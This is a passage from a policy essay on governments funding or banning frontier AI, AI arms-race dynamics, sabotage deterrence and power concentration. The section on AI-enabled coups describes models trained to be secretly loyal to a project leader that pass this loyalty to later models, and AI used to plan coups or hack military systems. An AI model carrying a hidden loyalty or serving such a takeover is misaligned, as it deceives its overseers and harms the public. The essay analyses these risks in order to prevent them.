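Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each government prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q should do the same if

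10q ≥ 2q + (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is at least one ninth, or about 11 percent, so even very imperfect inspections could make an agreement work.

The result depends on how much a government would gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, q would have to be at least 50 percent. If it were worth more than 10, each government should race regardless of what the other did. People who believe in the decisive prize probably value it at more than 10, because they expect the winner to avoid a war and keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman admit that fear can also override caution. A government might accept a 10 percent risk of human extinction if it saw a 20 percent chance that China would otherwise build superintelligence.

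Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, agree that a national project would provoke China, but they doubt that voluntary restraint would work. They argue that armies want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They expect governments to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

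A government that saw a rival approaching superintelligence might begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly corrupt the training run, attack the cooling or power systems, and finally bomb the data center. The threat of such attacks can deter rivals only if governments can see each other's projects, can damage them fairly easily, and fear a rival's success as much as its loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a data center to protect it is impractical, because construction would take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

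The threat of sabotage also lowers what a strategic funder should pay. In an earlier example, revenue and the strategic premium together made a run that cost $50 billion worth $70 billion. If a rival is 50 percent likely to wreck the run, the run's expected value falls to $35 billion, and it is no longer worth funding.

Deterrence of this kind could fail badly if governments misjudged what a data center was being used for. The chips that run models for customers can also train new ones, so a rival might attack a harmless data center or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose inspections, remote sites and clear warnings. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Funding a single state cluster would concentrate compute most effectively, but the cluster would be easier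 to identify and attack than several companies' data centers.

### One project, and the people in charge of it

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares a merged project with several competing ones. A merger would end the race among Western labs and might give the United States a big enough lead to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by speeding up, and a government that had justified the project as necessary to beat China would find it politically hard to stop. A single project might have better security but would also attract more serious attacks.

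Forethought is very uncertain about the overall effect of a merger but guesses that it would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. The group puts the chance of a catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10 percent and notes that many people put it higher, so others might weigh the risks differently. The comparison also assumes that several private labs would otherwise continue. After a crash, the alternative to a state project might be much slower scaling, which would weaken the case for the project.

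Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how concentrated power could become permanent. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI replaced them, a small group could take over a country with much less help. The report describes three ways this could happen:

- Leaders insist that military or government AI obey them personally.
- The head of an AI project trains models to be secretly loyal to him, and those models pass the loyalty on to the models they help build.
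- A few people keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup, hack military systems or design weapons.

Company executives, not only presidents, could do this. Rising costs and government-led mergers reduce the number of leading projects, so fewer people would have the skill to notice a hidden loyalty in an AI system. A state or founder who covers all of a lab's costs can also keep its AI's abilities secret, while a lab that needs customers has to share at least some of them with the public.

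Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Both measures are compatible with state funding. A government could pay three labs instead of one, though each would then have a smaller cluster, as discussed earlier.

The opposite worry is that too many people will have dangerous AI. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 essay on LessWrong, argues that if fewer groups have AGI, there will be fewer chances to lose control of it or misuse it. Governments can usually wait longer for results than companies can. The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together to slow the spread of nuclear weapons while building their own. The essay concedes that government control could concentrate power and make the race more hostile.

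AI models are harder to contain than nuclear weapons. The same essay notes that the US government greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but failed to control cryptography, which people can copy as software. A trained model is also software, and Washington can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one. Chips are physical objects, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track them the way they track enriched uranium.

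Controlling a frontier AI project mostly delays others from matching its results. Epoch AI's best guess is that training methods become ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, if the methods leak, matching the results of a $3 billion training run would cost about $300 million a year later and $30 million the year after that. Running the project in secret could slow the leak but probably not stop it.

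### A government can also forbid scaling

On September 23, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

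The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. Even if the next Congress passed it, Trump could veto it. But the ban also has some support inside the AI industry, where employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill.

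Neither a founder with unlimited money nor a foreign fund that wanted to train models in the United States could lawfully avoid such a ban. National-security fears might lead Congress to pay for a larger training run, but they could also lead it to prohibit one.

Financial support for AI companies would make it more expensive for a government to stop AI scaling. If the government had guaranteed $100 billion of data center loans and then imposed a ban that left the data centers empty, it would have to repay the lenders. If it had promised households a dividend from donated AI shares, the ban would reduce the dividend. A government that wants to be free to stop scaling therefore has a reason not to invest in it.

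### Would a crash still buy time?

Some people who worry about AI hope a market crash would slow scaling and give safety researchers more time. How much time depends mainly on whether training methods keep improving. Suppose that each year the compute for the largest run grows fourfold and methods become ten times more efficient, so effective compute grows fortyfold. Suppose also that after a crash, budgets stay flat and compute grows only 30 percent a year, from better chips.

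| Yearly gain from better methods | Time for a thousandfold increase before the crash | After the crash | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.9 years | 2.7 years | 10 months |
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 7.2 years | 3.9 years |

The delay would probably be longer than ten months even if methods are now improving tenfold a year, because labs would have less compute for the experiments that lead to new methods.

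The delay caused by a crash would disappear if a state paid for fourfold growth, but most of it would remain if the state only kept one lab going on a flat budget. The history of Concorde and the nuclear arsenal suggests that the second outcome is at least as likely, so a crash could still leave more time for safety work even if governments spent a great deal.

If a crash slowed AI development, safety researchers might not be able to use the extra time well, because AI companies employ many of them and could lay them off. If the most capable models moved to a secret government site, researchers outside it would have to study older ones. They could miss dangers that appear only in the most capable models, and no outsider could check the government's tests. Governments could prevent some of this by funding safety research and giving outside experts access to the models, both of which cost far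 less than a new computing cluster.

### Two governments or many companies

Two governments have some clear advantages over a dozen companies in negotiating a slowdown. Competing companies that agree to limit development may violate antitrust law, while governments can sign treaties and send inspectors. Companies seem to know this. On the day Sanders and Casar presented their bill, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

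Governments can negotiate about AI without funding it. Nearly all frontier labs are in the United States or China, so one law in each country could limit them even if private investors paid for everything. State funding would give officials more direct control over the labs, but it would also make those officials responsible for projects they had promised would win.

Verification could be harder too. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who find that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that can prove compliance often also reveal military secrets. Huge training clusters are fairly well suited to a treaty, because satellites can see them and they look different from most civilian computing. That would change if developers learned to spread training over many ordinary data centers.

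Military work is an obvious way to keep a state-funded cluster busy between training runs. But if the same cluster ran the army's AI, foreign inspectors could hardly check the training without learning about military operations, and the government would have a good reason to keep them out. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping training and military computing at separate sites. A defense ministry would have to accept that extra cost when it builds the cluster, probably long before any treaty exists.
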